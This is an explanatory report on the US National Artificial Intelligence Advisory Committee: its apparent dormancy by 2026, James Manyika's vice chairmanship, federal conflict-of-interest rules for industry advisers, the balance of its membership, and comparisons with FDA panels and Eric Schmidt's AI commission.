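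The government has not formally abolished the committee. NIST was still accepting nominations in July 2026, when it last updated its page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*. It had also added to the page that members might be asked for advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, which suggests that officials at least considered using the committee. But no meetings were scheduled, and anyone who wanted the names of current members had to email NIST.

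The published terms suggest that the committee has only four members left and no chair or vice chair. Of the 27 people listed as serving in January 2025, 23 had terms ending that April. The other four had joined in September 2024, with terms running to September 2027: Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer; Beth Cobert, a former acting head of the federal personnel agency; Angie Cooper of the policy institute Heartland Forward; and Christopher Howard of Arizona State University. The law enforcement subcommittee's terms all ended in March 2026. No later appointments appear to be public, though the commerce secretary could have made some without announcing them.

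Congress has shown some interest in renewing the Initiative Act. In January 2026 a House subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, at a hearing intended partly to inform a renewal, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). In February four senators introduced a bill on AI standards (U.S. Senate, *S. 3952*, 2026). The same four had sponsored a 2024 bill that, according to the advisory committee, cited its work. The hearing and the new bill are not enough to revive the advisory committee, which already has a legal basis but is not meeting and probably has no members.

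### When Manyika's vice chairmanship ended

Manyika's biographies differ on when he stopped being vice chair, and no public record settles the question. The best evidence is the archived committee page, which lists him as a member and vice chair from April 2022 to April 2025. But that copy dates from January 2025, so it cannot confirm that he left when his term was due to end.

Members may serve two consecutive three-year terms if the commerce secretary agrees, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, so Manyika could have stayed longer. There is no announcement that the secretary reappointed him, that he resigned or that anyone succeeded him. His term most likely expired in April 2025, about three months after the committee's last known meeting.

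## Conflict-of-interest rules and objections to industry executives as advisers

Google employed Manyika for the whole of his listed term on the committee and could legally pay him for days he spent on committee business. Most federal employees may not accept an outside salary for their government work, but the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* exempts special government employees, who are outside experts serving part-time or temporarily, and anyone who serves without pay.

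The limits on what such a member could advise on were tighter, but they still allowed a wide range of advice, particularly the general policy advice that made up most of the committee's work.

### What the law forbids

NAIAC wrote in its first report that the government had chosen the members "in their individual capacity". Under the 2024 charter from NIST, people chosen for their own expertise serve as special government employees. None of the first members was a registered lobbyist, but an executive whose colleagues do the lobbying does not have to register.

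Section 208 of the criminal code bars special government employees from some government business in which they have a financial interest. A member breaks this law only if all of the following are true:

- the member takes part "personally and substantially", which can mean giving advice as well as making decisions;
- the business is a "particular matter", such as a contract, an application or a legal claim;
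- the member has a financial interest in it, or someone whose interests count as the member's does;
- the member knows about that interest.

A member's interests also include those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, a prospective employer the member is negotiating with, and any organisation the member works for or helps to run. Google's financial interests therefore counted as Manyika's, whether or not he would profit personally. So did those of any non-profit on whose board he sat.

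Section 208 applies only to a "particular matter", which federal ethics regulations limit to business that focuses on specific parties or on a discrete, identifiable class, such as drug manufacturers. The law does not cover broad policy that affects a large and varied group. This is sensible up to a point, since otherwise almost anyone with a job would have a conflict over economic policy. But it means that much of NAIAC's advice, for example on labour statistics or AI literacy, was probably too general for section 208 to apply.

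### The exemption for advisory committee members

Some advice is narrower and affects one class of companies. In these cases, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) allows special government employees on advisory committees to take part even though their employer has an interest. The matter must have no "special or distinct effect" on the employer or the employee beyond its effect on the whole class.

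In one official example, a chemist at a drug company joins a committee on standards for AIDS vaccine trials. The chemist's employer is developing an AIDS vaccine, so the standards will affect it. The chemist may still help write the advice, because the standards will affect every other developer in the same way.

The exemption covers the member's job but not shares in the employer. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Ethics Training for Special Government Employees*, it also excludes other financial interests in the employer and does not apply to independent contractors, such as some consultants.

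A separate exemption covers small shareholdings. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets the limits, which apply to the combined holdings of the member, the member's spouse and their minor children.

| Subject of the advice | Employer's interest | Publicly traded shares |
|---|---|---|
| Broad policy affecting many kinds of people and organisations | No restriction | No restriction |
| A matter affecting a class of companies | Member may take part if the employer has no special stake | Exempt up to $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
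| A contract, grant or case with specific parties | Member must withdraw | Exempt up to $15,000 in the parties |

The eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal code, still included these regulations in July 2026, though the dollar limits above are the 2021 figures.

The limits on shares matter more for executives than for most advisers, because large technology companies pay their senior staff partly in stock. Manyika's holdings are not public, but it would be unusual for a Google senior vice president to own less than $25,000 of Alphabet stock. If he owned more, the exemption for his job would not have covered the stock, and he would have needed a waiver or had to withdraw when the committee discussed a matter affecting a class of companies that included Google. This does not suggest that he broke the rules, since officials could have issued a waiver or judged the committee's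 advice too broad for the rules to apply.

### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a Google employee sits on a committee considering whether the government should buy more computing power for university researchers. Advice simply to support research may be broad policy, but advice to buy capacity from cloud companies affects an identifiable class that includes Google.

The employee's job is probably not an obstacle, because Amazon, Microsoft and smaller suppliers would benefit too. But the number of companies that would benefit matters. Another part of the same regulations uses the same test in an example about a grant programme for jet propulsion research. An official on leave from a university may not help design the programme if that university is one of only two or three likely to win a grant. By the same reasoning, a Google employee should not help write advice that only Google and one or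 two rivals could satisfy. NAIAC recommended a range of suppliers for its national computing resource, which made such a conflict less likely.

The employee's shares could still create a conflict of interest. If the employee owns $20,000 of Alphabet stock and a spouse owns $8,000, their combined $28,000 exceeds the $25,000 limit for one company. The employee would have to sell some shares, get a waiver or withdraw.

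Suppose the committee has to advise a department on whether to renew a contract with Google. The exemption does not apply, because the contract involves a specific party. The Google employee must withdraw from the discussion and the vote unless officials grant a waiver. Selling every share would not change this, because Google's interest would still count as the employee's. An Amazon employee might also have to withdraw if Amazon were competing for the work.

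Withdrawals would not necessarily stop the committee from acting. Under the 2024 charter, a quorum is a majority of the members who have no conflict in the matter. If half of a 26-member committee had conflicts, seven of the other 13 would form a quorum.

### The antitrust cases against Google

NAIAC advised on national policy, so it had little reason to discuss individual contracts. The nearest equivalent during Manyika's term was the federal government's litigation against his employer, Google. The Justice Department had sued the company over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The department sued again in January 2023 over advertising technology, and another judge ruled largely in the department's favour in April 2025.

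None of the 24 actions in NAIAC's first report concerns either lawsuit, but the search case later came to involve AI. In November 2024 the department asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark was one of the committee's original members. The department dropped that request in March 2025. A Google employee could not have advised the government on the request without a waiver.

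The litigation did not bar Manyika from advising on general AI policy, and the government evidently did not think it should. The commerce secretary had to consult the attorney general, among other officials, about the committee's members, and the Justice Department was already suing Google over search.

### Waivers and disclosure

Officials can waive section 208 for an individual member if they decide in writing, before the member takes part, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's integrity. For advisory committees, they can instead certify that the government's need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. Congress added this second option in 1989, and it is more permissive because the interest does not have to be small.

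Whoever is responsible for appointing the member makes the decision. For NAIAC, that is the Commerce Department. A department that has recruited a well-known executive has some reason to conclude that it needs that person.

The public has few ways to check advisers for conflicts of interest. Under the 2024 charter, members report their finances every year on a confidential form and complete ethics training. An agency has to release a waiver only if someone requests it, and it may withhold some details. A stricter 1989 version of the law required agencies to send waivers to the Office of Government Ethics, which had to make them public, but Congress changed this in 1990. The earlier rule was better because publishing a waiver costs very little and would let outsiders judge the government's reasons without seeing a member's full finances.

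The charter also provides for representative members, whom the government appoints to speak for a particular interest. Their allegiance is clear, but Section 208, the main legal safeguard, does not apply to them because they are not government employees. NAIAC's designated federal officer tells each member which category applies to them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines the two approaches on some of its panels. An industry representative may be a special government employee and may discuss a product even while working for a competitor and owning its stock, but has no vote. NAIAC gave company employees a vote and treated them as independent experts. Taking away their votes would have made little difference because the committee worked by consensus, but the FDA's label, "industry representative", makes clearer why a company employee is on the panel.

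### Who sat on the committee

Ethics rules apply to individuals and cannot prevent a committee from leaning towards one group. The Federal Advisory Committee Act addresses that problem by requiring a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view. When Congress passed the act, advisory committees were suspected of favouring industry, particularly in regulated fields, according to *Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (1989), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the agency that examines federal administrative procedure.

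The 26 members named in NAIAC's first report consisted of:

- 12 company employees;
- the head of a software trade association;
- seven academics;
- six people from non-profits, policy groups or organised labour.

Industry therefore held exactly half the seats. It had held 13 of 27 before Zoë Baird left.

The narrow range of companies is a better objection than industry's half share, large as that is. The charter calls for "companies across diverse sectors", but all 12 were technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and IBM. No member worked for a hospital, a bank or a manufacturer, although such organisations buy AI systems and are affected by their errors. No member came from a federal laboratory either, although the charter lists these laboratories as a source of members. Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, was the only member from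 organised labour.

The industry members did not all want the same things, however. Liz O'Sullivan and Navrina Singh ran start-ups that sold tools for managing AI risks, so stricter rules could have brought them customers. A member's current job is also a crude measure of their outlook. Susan Gonzales, for example, counts as a non-profit member but previously worked on community engagement for Meta and Comcast.

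### The four members who wanted more

The clearest objection to corporate influence came from inside the committee. O'Sullivan and Ballantyne joined Janet Haven, the head of the research institute Data & Society, and Frank Pasquale, a law professor, in a separate statement in the first report. They supported many of the recommendations but wanted US policy to put civil and human rights "over corporate concerns".

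They had tried to base the committee's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles that the White House had published in October 2022. They called the report's mention of the Blueprint "insufficient". They argued that AI companies had amassed so much money, data, computing power and talent that executive orders and agency programmes were not enough. They wanted Congress to pass new laws, starting with data privacy. They also called for public-interest audits and impact assessments of companies' systems, and a way for people harmed by AI to obtain redress.

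They also wanted the committee to examine protections for low-paid workers whom algorithms hire, monitor and fire, and the effects of increasingly humanlike AI in fields such as care work and education. Some of their colleagues evidently disagreed with parts of this, since the four wrote that members held a range of views and that the public deserved to see those differences.

They did not accuse Manyika or any other member of a conflict of interest, and did not name anyone who had opposed their proposals. Their statement is good evidence that the committee considered a rights-based approach and did not fully adopt it, but weaker evidence that company employees were the reason.

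### Did industry members weaken the advice?

The main argument for appointing executives is that they know how companies build and test AI. In a personal statement in the first report, Clark described how developers notice an odd trait in a model, find a way to measure it and test for it continually. Clark thought the government needed similar measurements of AI as a whole. An outsider could have recommended this too, but probably with less knowledge of how testing works in practice.

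The first report contains surprisingly little of this inside knowledge. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were developing large language models, yet the committee left generative AI for later. Some of the report's most detailed findings, on missing agency plans and civil rights staff, came from academic research and government budget documents. The committee's 2024 paper on AI safety is better evidence for including industry members, since company employees helped write its criticism of common methods of testing AI.

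Critics can point to the committee's soft recommendations. None of the 24 actions would have imposed a new legal duty on every company that develops AI. The committee mostly asked the government to hire people, spend money, coordinate and do research, and NIST's risk framework was voluntary.

An industry-controlled committee might well have produced such a list, but so might any committee that had to reach consensus and whose main legal task was to advise on a federal AI programme. The academic and non-profit members also endorsed the report, and the committee sometimes gave advice that companies had commercial reasons to dislike, such as its warning about concentrated power in computing.

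A more specific worry is that industry members could control the agenda. Manyika was a member of all five working groups. Victoria Espinel, who ran the software trade association BSA, chaired the group on trustworthy AI, and 10 of the 24 actions fall under that theme. The first of the 10 was to promote NIST's framework, which Espinel praised in a personal statement. Software companies have an obvious reason to prefer voluntary guidance such as this to regulation. But according to the report, both civil rights organisations and industry supported the framework, so Espinel's role does not explain its popularity.

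Members also got access that other companies and campaigners did not. Seven federal bodies, including the White House and the Justice Department, briefed the working groups during the first year. The full committee debated in public, but federal open-meeting rules generally do not apply to working groups that report to a full committee. The committee's report thanks 35 people for supporting its work but does not name their employers, so it does not show whether staff from members' companies helped with the drafting.

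Corporate influence is more likely to have affected what the committee left out than what it wrote. Privacy legislation and mandatory audits had supporters on the committee but were left off its list of actions. There is no record of who argued against them, so it is impossible to know how much the industry members influenced the outcome.

### Evidence from drug panels

The best studies of conflicts on advisory committees come from medicine, where panels vote on individual products and members disclose their ties. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings of FDA drug panels for a 2006 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only about 1 percent of members withdrew. The link between conflicts and votes was weak, and excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the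 overall result at any meeting.

In a 2014 study in the *Milbank Quarterly*, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the company whose product was under review were more likely to vote for it, while those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias.

An executive's ties are mostly to one company, so Pham-Kanter's result is a reason to keep a Google employee away from decisions about Google, as Section 208 already does. Neither study provides much evidence about general policy advice, where there is no product to approve and a committee may never hold a recorded vote on a disputed point.

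### Eric Schmidt and later panels

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, faced stronger criticism over a similar role. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, until it closed in 2021. For part of that time he was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company, and he held a large stake in it.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued the commission over its secrecy, and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that the commission had to comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he was chair without publicly disclosing the investments. CNBC did not find that he had broken any ethics rules.

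Manyika's case is milder because he was vice chair and his committee was subject to the act from the beginning. Less money was also at stake. Schmidt's commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, whereas NAIAC's proposed research institute would have cost $12 million a year. But the complaint about private holdings applies to both men, because the public cannot check confidential disclosure forms for conflicts.

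President Trump has since given technology executives and investors a larger role. In January 2025 he re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, with the venture capitalist David Sacks as a co-chair. In March 2026 he appointed members including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Most of the appointees were executives, founders or investors, so NAIAC looks fairly balanced by comparison.

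Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was also a special government employee. The White House was more open about his finances in that it published waivers describing some of his investments and explaining why he could work on policies that might affect them.
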